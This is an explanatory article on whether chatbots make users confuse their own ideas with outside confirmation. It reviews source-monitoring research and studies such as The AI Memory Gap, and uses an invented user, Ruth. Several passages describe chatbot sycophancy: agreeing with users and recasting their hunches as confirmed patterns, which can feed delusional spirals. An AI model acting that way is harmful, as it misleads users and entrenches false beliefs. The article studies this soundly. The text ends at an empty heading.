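# Can conversational AI impair users' ability to tell their own ideas from outside confirmation?

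## The question, with the terms it needs

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer messages in fluent, conversational language. People use them to look things up, to write, and to think aloud by trying out an explanation or a plan. The reply often contains the user's own idea in better words. Psychologists have studied for decades how people distinguish what they thought from what they heard or read, and how they come to confuse the two. A newer question is whether talking to a chatbot makes that confusion more likely, and whether it leads people to mistake their own belief, repeated by the chatbot, for outside support. The question drew wide attention in 2025, when newspapers reported on people who had formed false beliefs, or become more convinced of them, during long exchanges with a chatbot.

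Ruth, an invented user, has had headaches at work for two months, and two of her colleagues complain of tiredness. One evening she tells a chatbot that she keeps wondering about the new ventilation, since it all sort of started around then. The chatbot replies that she has noticed a pattern in which several people in one office developed symptoms after the ventilation system changed. It adds that badly maintained systems can spread mould spores, and that people whose symptoms come from a building often feel better at weekends. The chatbot has no information about Ruth's building except what she typed. A week later she explains the theory to a colleague and says, "the AI found this too".

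Two mistakes could explain that remark. The first is source confusion, in which Ruth has lost track of who contributed what. She now remembers the tidy version and may believe that the chatbot proposed it. Or she may remember noticing the weekend detail herself, though she never compared her weekends with her weekdays. The second is overcounted agreement, in which she remembers the exchange exactly. She knows that the ventilation was her idea and that the chatbot was answering her, but she still counts the answer as a second opinion, as if someone else had looked into the matter and reached the same conclusion. The word "too" suggests overcounted agreement, since it implies that she had the idea first. But she could be right about where the theory came from and wrong about where the weekend detail came from, in which case she would be making both mistakes.

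Ruth's second opinion falls short because it is not independent. Independent confirmation is support from a source whose verdict was not derived from the user's own statement and would probably have been different if the belief were false. An engineer who samples the air without having heard Ruth's theory could provide it. If Ruth had blamed the new lighting instead, the chatbot might just as easily have stated that theory clearly and added details about flicker and glare. If so, its reply is very weak evidence about the ventilation. The reply still gives her something to look into, since the remark about mould is true of buildings in general and she may not have known it.

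Researchers need different evidence for the two mistakes. For source confusion, they test memory. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) found that 184 participants were worse at identifying where an idea had come from a week later if a chatbot had been involved in the work. That result doesn't show how much weight they gave the chatbot's contribution. To detect overcounted agreement, researchers have to measure how much a person's confidence in a belief changes when the chatbot agrees, and compare that with how much it should change. This mistake can occur without any memory failure. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) shows this with a mathematical model of a user who reasons flawlessly, except that she takes the chatbot for an impartial source. Even she can enter a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which confidence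 in a false belief keeps rising.

The two mistakes also need different remedies. A saved transcript, or a display that marks which sentences the user wrote, would help with source confusion, because Ruth could scroll up and find the ventilation in her own message. It would not help with overcounted agreement, because in that case she already knows the idea was hers. For that, she needs to learn how readily the chatbot agrees or, better, get a measurement from someone who has not heard her theory. A warning about agreeable chatbots, however, would not help her remember who brought up weekends. Source confusion can also lead to overcounted agreement. Once Ruth forgets that the theory was hers, the chatbot seems to have reached it without her, which gives her what seems a good reason to count its version as independent.

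### Remembering where an idea came from

Source monitoring is judging where a remembered idea, statement or event came from. Johnson and Mitchell, in the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, give everyday examples, such as deciding whether you took your medicine or only thought about taking it. When source monitoring fails, a person may tell a joke to the friend who told it to them. On their account, a memory typically has no label stating its origin, so people infer the origin from what the memory contains and what they expect memories of that kind to be like. Healthy, honest people therefore sometimes get it wrong.

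Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what a person thought or imagined from what came from outside. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the idea in 1981, and it became part of the broader source monitoring framework about a decade later. Ruth relies on reality monitoring when she asks herself whether the ventilation theory was her own or the chatbot's. *Investigating the roles of medial prefrontal and superior temporal cortex* uses the term external source monitoring for a different judgement, such as whether an outside detail came from the chatbot or a newspaper. Mistakes there matter too, because Ruth may well give a sentence more weight if she remembers it as journalism.

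There are two kinds of reality-monitoring error. In an internalising error, a person remembers someone else's idea as their own. Ruth would make this error if she remembered the weekend detail as her own observation. In an externalising error, a person remembers their own idea as coming from someone or something else, as Ruth would if she credited the chatbot with the ventilation theory. If she made both errors when telling a colleague, the colleague would think that she had observed something and the AI had explained it, when in fact the explanation was Ruth's and nobody had made the observation.

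Most of what psychologists know about these errors comes from simple materials. In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) tested memory for familiar word pairs such as "bacon and eggs". They suggest that the same processes might also identify the sources of knowledge, attitudes and beliefs. That is uncertain, because a theory about one's own office, talked over for half an hour, leaves a much richer memory than a word pair does, and its source could be easier or harder to identify.

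### What goes into a chatbot's reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a great deal of text how to continue whatever text it receives. It produces a reply by continuing the conversation so far, one small piece at a time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers building on its Claude models, explains that the programmer usually sends the full conversation history with every request. The programmer can even write the earlier replies by hand, and the model will continue from them. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes how each new reply becomes part of the input for later ones. When Ruth sends her second message, the input therefore contains both her own statement of the ventilation theory and the chatbot's better-worded version.

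Much of a reply does come from sources other than the user. The remark about mould drew on the model's training, and many chatbots can also search the web. But Ruth's message determined which facts were relevant, since a chatbot responds to a message about ventilation with facts about ventilation.

So far this describes any chatbot, even a candid one. Many also show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user regardless of the truth. Researchers attribute it largely to training on human ratings of replies. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates agreement, in which a model adopts the user's position, from praise, in which it rates the position or the person highly, and notes that a model can do either without the other. Ruth's chatbot never told her that she was right or clever, but it accepted her framing and offered only details that supported it. This is closer to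 what the same paper describes as social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user by implication.

Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, distinguish sycophancy from two other patterns that might feed a false belief: mirroring the user's language, and elaborating the user's ideas with content tailored to that person. Researchers disagree about how to classify plain restatement. A reflective summary is all or part of a reply that shows understanding by restating what the user has just said. Human counsellors often use the technique, but *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) counts it as a form of sycophancy, and the most common one, at 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. Whether a summary is sycophantic probably depends on its wording. One that opens with "you are wondering whether" endorses nothing, whereas Ruth's chatbot wrote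 that she had noticed a pattern, which implies that the pattern was real.

### From restating to an entrenched belief

These concepts suggest one way a chatbot could do harm. The chatbot restates a user's belief, and the user loses track of whose idea it was (source confusion), then takes the reply for independent confirmation (overcounted agreement). Because the belief now seems to have been double-checked, the user checks it less and it becomes entrenched.

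Belief evaluation means checking a candidate belief against evidence, background knowledge and other people before accepting or keeping it, and it weakens when the user checks less. Connors and Halligan (2015), in *A cognitive account of belief*, treat evaluation as one stage in forming a belief. At this stage, the candidate has to explain whatever prompted it and fit what the person already believes. They also note that people form some beliefs by accepting information from a trusted or authoritative source. Ruth could evaluate her theory by asking the building manager when the contractors did the work, or by asking people on a floor with the old system how they feel. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, warn that during long and absorbing exchanges, users can come to check their beliefs only within the conversation. Ruth would then put her doubts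 to the chatbot and get answers that draw on the same transcript.

Each step in this chain can occur without leading to the next. Ruth may read the polished version of her theory and still remember that it was hers. She may wrongly credit the chatbot with the theory but give it no weight because she thinks chatbots guess. She may count the agreement as a second opinion and so feel bold enough to ask for an air test, which means she checks more than before. She may stop checking but still drop the theory as soon as her headaches clear. The order isn't fixed either, because people can overcount agreement without source confusion. At the end of the chain, cause and effect could even be reversed. Morrin and colleagues note that a developing delusion may lead to heavier chatbot use, as someone whose experience is already turning strange or frightening looks for reassurance. Evidence that people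 misremember who had an idea is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they cling to it.

### Delusions and the label "AI psychosis"

At the extreme, an entrenched belief may be a delusion, which the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, defines as a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 adds that the belief is not normal in the person's culture. Ruth does not have a delusion, because she will give up her theory if the building manager shows her that the contractors came a month after her first headache. If she replied that somebody had forged the dates, and explained away all other evidence in the same way, her belief would begin to fit the definition. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object that the DSM-5 wording makes it hard to tell delusions from superstition, conspiratorial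 thinking or religious experience. The objection is fair, but the definition does at least separate a fixed belief from an ordinary mistake.

Psychosis is a serious loss of contact with shared reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking. "AI psychosis" is the popular label, not a recognised diagnosis, for cases in which such symptoms appear or worsen during intensive chatbot use. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence for it as media reports, individual case reports and early observational data.

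Some researchers prefer the term "AI-associated delusions", partly because most of the reported cases involve delusions, while hallucinations are rare and disordered thought is not prominent. Morrin and colleagues use it for fixed false beliefs that emerge or grow stronger in a user's conversations with a chatbot, often without the wider symptoms of a psychotic disorder. Augustin and colleagues distinguish it from general emotional harm and from overtrust in a humanlike machine. The word "associated" also rightly leaves the cause open, because, as Augustin and colleagues acknowledge, no reported case has established that the chatbot caused the delusion.

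Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, choose "AI-induced psychosis" as a working term because it is precise about origins, but they say they do not mean "induced" causally. Those two positions are hard to reconcile, and most readers will take the word to imply a cause. A disagreement about the cases themselves underlies the choice of name. Tong and colleagues see a resemblance to schizophrenia, in part because some users withdraw from other people, and social withdrawal is one of the "negative symptoms" of that illness, meaning a loss of normal functions. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that a person who avoids the family and talks to a chatbot for hours has redirected their social life rather than lost it. Their reading of the behaviour seems better, but most of the people in these reports never had a structured psychiatric assessment that could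 settle the question.

Nielsen and Osler reject both "AI psychosis" and "AI-induced psychosis" as names for a new disorder. They argue that "AI psychosis" groups together conditions that may need different treatment, merely because a chatbot features in all of them. They liken "AI-induced psychosis", at its worst, to "job loss psychosis". They also fear that people will hide their chatbot use or put off seeking help to avoid the label. But they think the label is politically useful, because an alarming name puts pressure on companies and regulators. That may be a good reason for campaigners to keep the phrase, but it doesn't show whether the disorder exists.

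None of these labels fits Ruth. Morrin and colleagues describe a larger group of users who have no disorder but whose convictions shift gradually over many conversations, an effect they call epistemic drift. If the chain from restating to entrenched belief occurs at all, it probably mostly affects this group.

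## How memory credits an idea to oneself or to someone else

The first step in that chain is a failure of memory, which psychologists studied long before people used chatbots. In their experiments, people think up ideas together and later try to recall who thought of what. They sometimes claim other people's ideas as their own, and sometimes credit their own ideas to others.

### How people work out a source

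Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out the full framework in a 1993 article, *Source Monitoring*. People can infer where a memory came from because different kinds of experience tend to leave different kinds of memory. Memories of things seen or heard usually have more sensory detail and a firmer sense of time and place, while memories of things imagined or worked out usually have more traces of the mental work, which psychologists call cognitive operations. If Ruth can picture the sentence about weekends on her screen, she will probably conclude that she read it. If she remembers lying in bed and counting back to the week her headaches began, she will conclude that she noticed the timing herself.

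These clues are right only on average. Some dreams, for example, are more vivid than some waking events. People also tend to judge a source quickly, though according to the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* they usually stop and check when a mistake would have serious consequences. Ruth might feel sure that she got the idea about the ventilation from the chatbot until she remembers complaining about it to her sister the weekend before. Errors become more common when two sources produced similar material, or when the person was distracted at the time. Even a word list can cause an externalising error. People who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" may later falsely remember hearing "needle", presumably because they thought of it while listening.

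When the clues to an idea's source are faint, people rely on cruder ones. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) discuss two in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*. The first is the strength of the memory. In a model by Marsh and Bower, people's own ideas leave the strongest memories on average, other people's ideas leave weaker ones, and new ideas are weakest. People therefore take a very strong memory to be their own idea and a middling one to be someone else's. Marsh and Landau found some support for this in 1995, when they asked participants to decide as fast as they could whether strings of letters were words. Participants were quicker with words that they later wrongly claimed to have thought of. The second is a rule of thumb that psychologists call "it had to be you", by which people credit an idea to someone else if they can't remember coming up with it. This rule produces externalising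 errors, which healthy volunteers make more often than internalising errors in many reality-monitoring studies. Garrison and colleagues found the same imbalance, and suggest that it could arise when thinking of a word leaves too faint a memory of the effort.

Effort can also mislead people in the other direction, into claiming someone else's idea as their own. Preston and Wegner (2007), in *The Eureka Error*, had pairs of people take turns solving anagrams while squeezing a handgrip. Participants more often claimed a partner's answer if they had squeezed hard during the puzzle and eased off as the answer appeared. A hard-to-read font had a similar effect. Participants claimed fewer of their partner's answers when they paid attention to the real source of the effort. Apparently, they took strain followed by relief as a sign that they had solved the puzzle. Someone who struggles to put a worry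 into words, and then reads a clear version of it, may have much the same feeling.

### Claiming other people's ideas

Most experiments on this error follow a design that Brown and Murphy published in 1989. Members of a group take turns answering a prompt, such as naming kinds of fruit. Each member then tries to recall only their own answers, and finally tries to think of new answers that nobody has given. Brown and Murphy found that people gave other members' answers more often than chance would explain, both when recalling their own and when trying to be original. Psychologists call this unconscious plagiarism.

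The recall stage is closer to Ruth's situation, because she is trying to say what she had thought. In the original version, though, participants had to recall as many answers as they had first given, so some may have filled the gaps with answers they suspected weren't theirs. Later experimenters have often let people leave blanks, and the errors persist.

In a real dispute about plagiarism, the accused has usually done more than hear an idea once. In a series of experiments, Stark and Perfect therefore had participants either think of improvements to an idea or just picture it between the first session and the test. *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012) reports that improving someone else's idea once could triple the number of such ideas that people later claimed as their own, and improving it twice could raise the number as much as thirteenfold. Picturing an idea had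 no such effect, although it helped people recall their own ideas just as much as improving did. Offering money for avoiding plagiarism did not eliminate the effect of improving ideas, and a longer delay made it bigger.

The 2012 paper reports two experiments. In the first, students in groups of four suggested unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button, with each student giving four ideas per object. Straight afterwards, for one quarter of the group's ideas, they wrote down three changes that would make them more likely to use each idea in their own lives. For another quarter, they wrote down three changes that would make each idea more useful to someone aged 65 or over. They pictured the ideas in a third quarter and rated how easy each was to picture and how well it would work. They did not see the remaining quarter again. A week later, they tried to recall their own ideas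 and were told not to guess. The second experiment followed the same plan, but the students suggested improvements to their course, their university, the city centre and student life. Twenty-seven students completed the first experiment and 29 the second.

The table shows the average number of other people's ideas that each student claimed, and the share of the ideas recalled as "mine" that came from someone else.

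| What the student did with the ideas | Object uses: ideas claimed | Object uses: share of recall | Student life: ideas claimed | Student life: share of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.26 | 15.6% | 0.62 | 26.8% |
| Pictured them | 0.50 | 15.6% | 0.66 | 21.7% |
| Improved them for own use | 1.37 | 36.6% | 1.59 | 41.5% |
| Improved them for an older person | 1.35 | 36.2% | 1.59 | 41.1% |

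The effect is large, but students still did not take most of the ideas for their own. Each row covers twelve ideas from other people, so students who had improved those ideas later claimed roughly one in eight or nine.

Improving an idea for an older person had the same effect as improving it for oneself. This counts against the explanation that people claim an idea because they have filled it with details from their own lives. Perfect and Stark think that improving an idea takes much the same mental work as coming up with one, and that a week later people take the traces of that work as a sign that the idea was theirs.

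An improved idea is also richer in detail, and the detail alone might make it feel like one's own. Stark and Perfect tested this in 2006 by asking participants only to picture ideas that someone else had already improved. Participants claimed these ideas as their own no more often than ideas they had neither pictured nor improved. In Perfect and Stark's account, the detail made no difference because participants hadn't invented it, and people can distinguish the sensory traces of picturing an idea from the traces of inventing one.

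The quality of an idea doesn't seem to matter either. In another experiment, the experimenters assigned ratings to ideas arbitrarily, but participants believed the ratings came from judges. The number of improvements participants made to the ideas predicted which ones they later claimed as their own, but the ratings did not. Whether the partner who supplied an idea had said they were an expert on the subject also made no difference.

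Ruth's chatbot improved her idea for her, so she is most like the people who pictured someone else's improvements. If she merely read that symptoms caused by a building often ease at weekends, she should be fairly unlikely to remember the point as her own. If the chatbot had only hinted at it and she had worked out for herself how to compare her weekends with her weekdays, she would have done the kind of work that makes people claim ideas as their own. So although few people would see this as a reason to give up a chatbot that gets them to think, it may cause more internalising errors than one that does the thinking for them.

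### Giving one's own ideas away

Brown and Murphy's task can't detect the opposite error, crediting one's own idea to someone else, because participants never try to recall what others said. Hollins and colleagues added a test of memory for a partner's ideas. In their first experiment, 40 students worked in pairs and took turns saying words that began with given letters, such as BE. After three minutes of sudoku, each student tried to recall their own words for half of the letter pairs and their partner's words for the other half. The partner's words made up 6.5% of what students wrote down when recalling their own, and their own words made up 17.4% of what they wrote down when recalling their partner's. In a second experiment, which used categories such as sports and kitchen utensils and longer delays, the corresponding figures were 5.7% and 16.3% after a day, and 13.4% and 30.6% after a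 week.

These percentages are shares of what a person wrote down, and people remember their own ideas much better than anyone else's, so the percentages don't show that people give ideas away more readily than they steal them. After a week, students recalling their own answers got 17.3 right on average and added 3.25 of their partner's. Students recalling their partner's answers got only 10.1 right and added 6.5 of their own. Across both groups, students misplaced the two kinds of answer at nearly the same rate, putting 6.5 of the 23.8 answers of their own that they recalled (27%) and 3.25 of the 13.35 from their partner (24%) on the wrong list. In a follow-up experiment, students sorted everything they could recall into two columns, one for each person. After a week, they put 17.2% of their own answers and 22.1% of their partner's in the wrong column, and the difference was not statistically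 reliable.

So Ruth is about as likely to credit an idea of her own that she can still recall to the wrong source as she is one of the AI's. But if a colleague asks what the AI told her, she will credit the wrong source for more of her answer than if the colleague asks what she thought herself. When Ruth says "the AI found this too", she is recalling the AI's contribution, and people make more mistakes on that task.

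In a further experiment on how the errors arise, Hollins and colleagues asked 81 people to recall either their own or their partner's answers. They were told to write down everything that came to mind and to put anything that didn't belong in a separate column. On average, people trying to recall their partner's answers thought of about 41 of their own, while people trying to recall their own answers thought of about 32 of their partner's.

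They also applied a looser standard to the partner's list. After a week, people in both tasks wrote down about 22 answers that neither partner had given. Those recalling their own answers accepted about a quarter of these as genuine, whereas those recalling their partner's accepted about half. The "it had to be you" rule would produce this difference. The simple strength model fits less well, because under it people recalling their own answers should accept a partner's answer more readily than a new one, since the partner's answer has left a stronger memory. Instead, they rejected the partner's answers more often, probably because they remembered something about hearing them.

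Other experiments suggest that people also consider who contributed most of the ideas. Marsh, Landau and Hicks (1997) found that people who had produced ideas in groups credited their own ideas to others more often than they claimed other people's. Most ideas in a group come from someone else, so "someone else" is a sensible guess for anyone who can't remember. Participants who had contributed a larger share credited fewer of their own ideas to others and claimed more of other people's. Perfect, Field and Jones (2009) found that when nobody had worked on the ideas further, participants more often credited their own to others, but when they had improved the ideas, they more often claimed other people's.

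This is consistent with the finding that people exaggerate their part in joint work. In 1979, Ross and Sicoly asked both partners in couples how much of the housework they each did themselves, and the two answers often added up to more than 100%. The partners were estimating their overall shares, not identifying who had a particular idea. Ruth could believe that she did most of the thinking and still credit the chatbot with the one idea that was certainly hers.

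### Reality monitoring in psychosis

Some symptoms of psychosis look like extreme externalising errors. Richard Bentall and colleagues hypothesised that people who hallucinate tend to attribute events in their own minds to the outside world when they are unsure of the source. *Neural Correlates of Aberrant Salience* (2021) is one of several reviews that discuss this hypothesis.

According to that review, such errors may contribute to hallucinations in particular. In a typical experiment, patients say or imagine some words, hear or read others, and later judge which were which.

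*Externalizing biases and hallucinations in source-monitoring, self-monitoring and signal detection studies* (Brookwell, Bentall and Varese, 2013) pooled 15 studies that compared 240 patients who hallucinated with 249 who did not. The patients who hallucinated showed a moderately to largely stronger bias towards crediting outside sources. The difference was about the same for emotional and neutral material.

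*Understanding source monitoring subtypes and their relation to psychosis* (Damiani, Donadeo and colleagues, 2022) combined 44 studies with 1,566 patients and 1,175 healthy people. On average, patients made more externalising errors than healthy people, by 0.41 of a standard deviation (a unit based on how widely individual scores vary), and more internalising errors, by 0.37. A gap of 0.41 means that the average patient makes more such errors than about two-thirds of healthy people. So patients as a group are worse at telling the two sources apart, and not much more prone to one error than to the other.

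Among patients, however, those with hallucinations made more externalising errors than those without, again by 0.41, or 0.37 after correcting for signs of publication bias. The gap in internalising errors was only 0.17, which could easily be due to chance.

*The noise in our brain* (Damiani, Cavicchioli and colleagues, 2023) separated the ability to tell sources apart from a general leaning towards one answer. Patients were clearly worse at telling sources apart, by 0.65. The estimated difference in leaning was nearly as large, at 0.59, but it was not statistically significant, and only seven studies had used this kind of measure. Patients in general may therefore still lean one way.

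There is much less evidence about delusions, and it doesn't point towards an externalising bias. *The Reality Monitoring Deficit as a Common Neuropsychological Correlate* compared 56 patients who had delusions with 42 who did not and with 50 healthy people. The patients with delusions showed a bias against externalising, both on a questionnaire about the causes of events and in a source-monitoring task. Worse source monitoring also doesn't reliably go with more severe symptoms, since only seven of the 19 studies that tested for this link in the 2022 meta-analysis found it. In *Is it inside my head?* (2026), patients with schizophrenia were no more likely than healthy people to remember imagined words as words they had heard. The patients' symptoms were fairly mild, though, and seven of the 23 had no hallucinations.

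Current evidence links the externalising bias to hallucinations rather than delusions. Hallucinations are rare in the reported cases of "AI psychosis", which limits what this research can explain about them.

It is also unclear how far the bias extends to people without a disorder. Brookwell and colleagues found it in healthy people who are prone to hallucinations, but *Testing continuum models of psychosis* found no reduction in source-monitoring ability in a similar group. *Misattributing the Source of Self-Generated Representations Related to Dissociative and Psychotic Symptoms* reports that people who scored higher on absorption, the tendency to become engrossed in something, were slightly more likely to credit the experimenter with items they had produced themselves. Long chatbot conversations can be engrossing too, but this study measured a lasting trait, so it doesn't show that an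 engrossing conversation would have the same effect.

### A partner that rewords one's ideas

No partner in these experiments restated the participant's own ideas in better words, so predictions about chatbots have to come from the general framework. Several clues would lead Ruth to credit the chatbot with the ventilation theory. She read the theory on a screen, which leaves sensory detail in memory. The chatbot's version was close to hers in meaning, and similar material is harder to trace to its source. The chatbot wrote most of the words in the conversation, so "the AI" is a reasonable guess when she can't remember whose idea it was. If the theory just occurred to her one afternoon, it may have left few traces of mental work.

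Other clues help Ruth correctly remember the theory as her own. She had to compose her message, and people remember what they produce better than what they receive. If she had spent weeks thinking about the theory, she would also have that work to remember.

A fluent reply could lead a user to mistake the chatbot's idea for her own or to credit the chatbot with hers. A clear statement comes to mind easily, and on the strength model an idea that comes to mind easily seems to be one's own. But a clear statement also takes little effort to read, which suggests that somebody else wrote it. The framework doesn't predict which clue will have more influence, so psychologists could use it to explain almost any result afterwards. It is more useful for predicting when errors will increase. Both errors should be more common after a week than after a day. Users should be more likely to credit the chatbot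 with their half-formed hunches than with theories they have argued through, and they should claim the chatbot's details mainly when they have developed those details themselves. Researchers have begun to test some of these predictions with chatbots.

These experiments also differ from a conversation with a chatbot because Hollins and colleagues replaced or discarded answers that repeated an earlier one, so every answer they scored had a single source. When a chatbot restates a user's idea, it produces this kind of repeat. Ruth thought of the ventilation theory and also read it in the reply, so she can accurately remember the chatbot telling her about it and still be wrong about who raised it. To get that right, she has to remember that her message came first.

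## What people remember about who had the idea after using a chatbot

The AI Memory Gap experiment by Zindulka and colleagues is the most direct test so far of how well people remember who had an idea after working with a chatbot.

### Ideas made alone and with a chatbot

Each of the 184 participants worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans or how students can fairly share the work on a group essay. They entered five ideas of one to three keywords for each problem, 40 in all. They thought of half the ideas alone. For the other half, they used a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 mini and pasted its words into the form, where they could delete text but not type. They then produced a one-sentence description of each idea, again alone for half and with the chatbot for the other half.

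Each participant therefore ended up with four kinds of solution. In two of them, the idea and the sentence came from different sources. One participant's own idea for the group essay was "each writes a paragraph". The chatbot turned it into a sentence about every student taking responsibility for a paragraph, so that all contribute equally and the parts form a cohesive essay. Ruth's chatbot did much the same to her remark about the ventilation. Another participant got the idea "resilient infrastructure" with the chatbot's help, then wrote a sentence about it without help, describing tough buildings and roads that can withstand storms.

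About six days later, participants saw 60 sentences, 40 from their own solutions and 20 new ones. Each appeared with its problem but without the original keywords. If participants remembered working on a solution, they said whether they had come up with the idea "on my own" or "with AI support", did the same for the sentence, and rated their confidence in each answer. Nobody had told them to expect a memory test, and fewer than one in ten guessed there would be one.

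Participants recognised 86.9% of the solutions they had worked on, and were most likely to fail to recognise those in which the chatbot had helped with both the idea and the sentence. The table shows what they said about the ideas behind the solutions they recognised. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants.

| Idea | Sentence | Said the idea was their own | Said it had AI support | Average confidence (0–100) |
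|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 7.6% | 85.2 |
| With AI | Own | 62.3% | 37.7% | 80.0 |
| Own | With AI | 64.0% | 36.0% | 80.3 |
| With AI | With AI | 20.7% | 79.3% | 78.9 |

Participants correctly remembered who had the idea 92.4% of the time when they had done everything themselves, and 79.3% of the time when the chatbot had helped with both the idea and the sentence. They did worse when it had helped with only one of the two. They were right 64.0% of the time if it had helped with the sentence, and 37.7% of the time, worse than a coin toss, if it had helped with the idea. The paper describes the drop from 92.4% to 37.7% as a 95% fall in the odds of a correct answer, from about 12 to 1 to about 0.6 to 1.

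Participants made both kinds of reality-monitoring error with the mixed solutions. When the chatbot had helped with an idea and they had described it in their own words, they made internalising errors about 62% of the time. This fits the older finding that people tend to claim other people's ideas after working to improve them. When the idea was their own but the chatbot had helped with the sentence, they made externalising errors about 36% of the time, nearly five times the rate for their own ideas that they had described themselves. If Ruth has come to think that the chatbot found the ventilation theory, her error is closest to an externalising error.

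In a statement from Universität Bayreuth, Zindulka describes both errors and says universities can't realistically expect students to report their AI use from memory. The figures for mixed solutions support him. Participants said "on my own" about 64% of the time when the idea was theirs and about 62% of the time when the chatbot had helped with it, so a participant's claim to the idea behind a mixed solution was almost no evidence of whose idea it was.

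One likely reason is that participants judged whose idea it was partly by how the sentence was written. More than half said they had used style as a clue, including tone, length, and British or American spelling. In a mixed solution, the style points to the wrong source for the idea. The authors recommend doing a task either entirely alone or entirely with AI, because participants remembered sources better when they had worked consistently. But someone who remembered nothing and judged every idea by the style of its sentence would also do well on the consistent solutions and badly on the mixed ones.

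The authors reply that participants must have been using real memories, because they identified who had written the sentences 79% to 92% of the time, whereas people asked to spot AI-written text in other experiments are right only 50% to 55% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, since most people know their own style better than a stranger's. Still, style can't explain everything. When participants had written the sentences themselves, they claimed 92% of their own ideas but only 62% of the chatbot's, so they must have remembered something about where the ideas came from.

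### Confidence in wrong answers

For mixed solutions, participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they correctly remembered who had the idea. When participants had produced both the idea and the sentence alone, they were about 11 points more confident in correct answers about the idea than in wrong ones. For mixed solutions, the difference was less than two points and could easily have been due to chance. When the chatbot had the idea and participants put it into words, higher confidence went with slightly lower accuracy. If Ruth tells her colleague that she is certain the theory came from the AI, the colleague should therefore give her certainty little weight.

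Participants also overestimated their overall accuracy, by an average of 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Those who thought they had done well on ideas had not reliably done better than the rest.

### Separating memory from guessing

A correct answer to a question with two options may be a lucky guess. To estimate how much participants remembered, Zindulka and colleagues used a multinomial processing tree, a model that divides each answer into possible mental steps and estimates the probability of each step from the overall pattern of answers. In their model, a participant first either recognises a solution or doesn't. Those who recognise it either remember the source of the idea and answer correctly, or don't remember and guess.

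For ideas, participants had an estimated .86 probability of recognising a solution. If they recognised it, they had a .39 probability of remembering its source. If they didn't remember the source, they guessed "with AI support" with probability .43 and "on my own" with probability .57.

Suppose a participant recognises 100 solutions whose ideas came with the chatbot's help. The participant remembers the source of 39 ideas and guesses about the other 61. Of those guesses, 43%, or about 26, are "with AI support", so about 65 answers are correct and 35 ideas are wrongly claimed as the participant's own. Now take 100 recognised solutions whose ideas were the participant's own. The participant again remembers 39 and guesses about 61, but this time the correct guess is "on my own", which adds about 35. About 74 answers are correct, and 26 of the participant's own ideas go to the AI. In symbols,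 the two rates are

.39 + (.61 × .43) ≈ .65 for ideas made with AI, and

.39 + (.61 × .57) ≈ .74 for people's own ideas.

By this estimate, people remembered the source of only about two in five ideas they recognised, and many of their correct answers were lucky guesses. They did better with sentences, remembering the source with probability .62. When they guessed, they tended to credit ideas to themselves but sentences to the AI, which they chose with probability .60. The authors suggest that a bare idea seems like one's own thought, while a fluent sentence seems to come from outside. Participants' tendency to credit themselves when guessing about ideas goes against the "it had to be you" rule.

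The model has two weaknesses that matter for Ruth. It uses one memory probability for all ideas, whoever wrote the sentence, so the 65% and 74% are averages over conditions in which accuracy ranged from 38% to 92%. The researchers also found patterns in the answers that the model doesn't reproduce, and they advise reading its estimates as summaries of average behaviour. More importantly, the model treats every source error as a wrong guess. It doesn't allow for someone who clearly "remembers" the chatbot proposing a theory when the chatbot only repeated it, so it can't be used to tell whether such false memories were common or absent among these participants.

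### Facts from an AI and facts from people

Ruth may also want to remember where she read that badly maintained ventilation can spread mould. This calls for external source monitoring, because all the possible sources are outside her own mind. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, tested whether people keep track of AI as a source when nobody asks them to. They told 101 German speakers to imagine doing research for a pub quiz. Participants read short descriptions of six websites, three with content written by AI, such as ChatGPT, and three with content written by humans, such as Wikipedia. They then read 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. After an unrelated task, they took an unannounced test with those statements and 42 new ones. For each statement, they chose the website where they had seen it or said that it was new.

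The test can show that someone remembers the type of source even if they have forgotten the exact website. Suppose the statement that volleyball was invented in Massachusetts appeared on ChatGPT. A participant who remembers only that an AI wrote it will choose one of the three AI sites, perhaps Gemini, rather than Wikipedia. If participants often choose the wrong site of the right type, they probably remember the type. The researchers again used a multinomial model to account for lucky guesses.

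Participants remembered the statements well but remembered almost nothing about their sources. The estimated probability of correctly identifying a statement as old or new was .79. The probability of remembering the exact site was .01 for AI sites and .05 for human ones. If participants had forgotten the site, the probability of remembering that its content was human-written was .12, and the probability of remembering that it was AI-written was zero.

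Metzger and colleagues caution that participants may have ignored the sources in the first place. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, an experiment with labelled texts, supports that possibility. Of the participants whose text carried an AI label, 58.5% said afterwards that no source had been given. But among the 159 who did notice a source, 135 correctly named ChatGPT or AI, so those who took in the label mostly remembered it, at least for a short time.

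A chatbot user will almost certainly notice that a chatbot is replying, so Ruth starts with a better chance than these participants. She could still lose track later, once she has also read two health articles and a search engine's AI summary that mention mould. If she remembers the articles, the summary and the chatbot's reply simply as four sources, she will overestimate how many people have looked into it, because two of them were AI-written replies to her own questions.

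### False details from a chatbot

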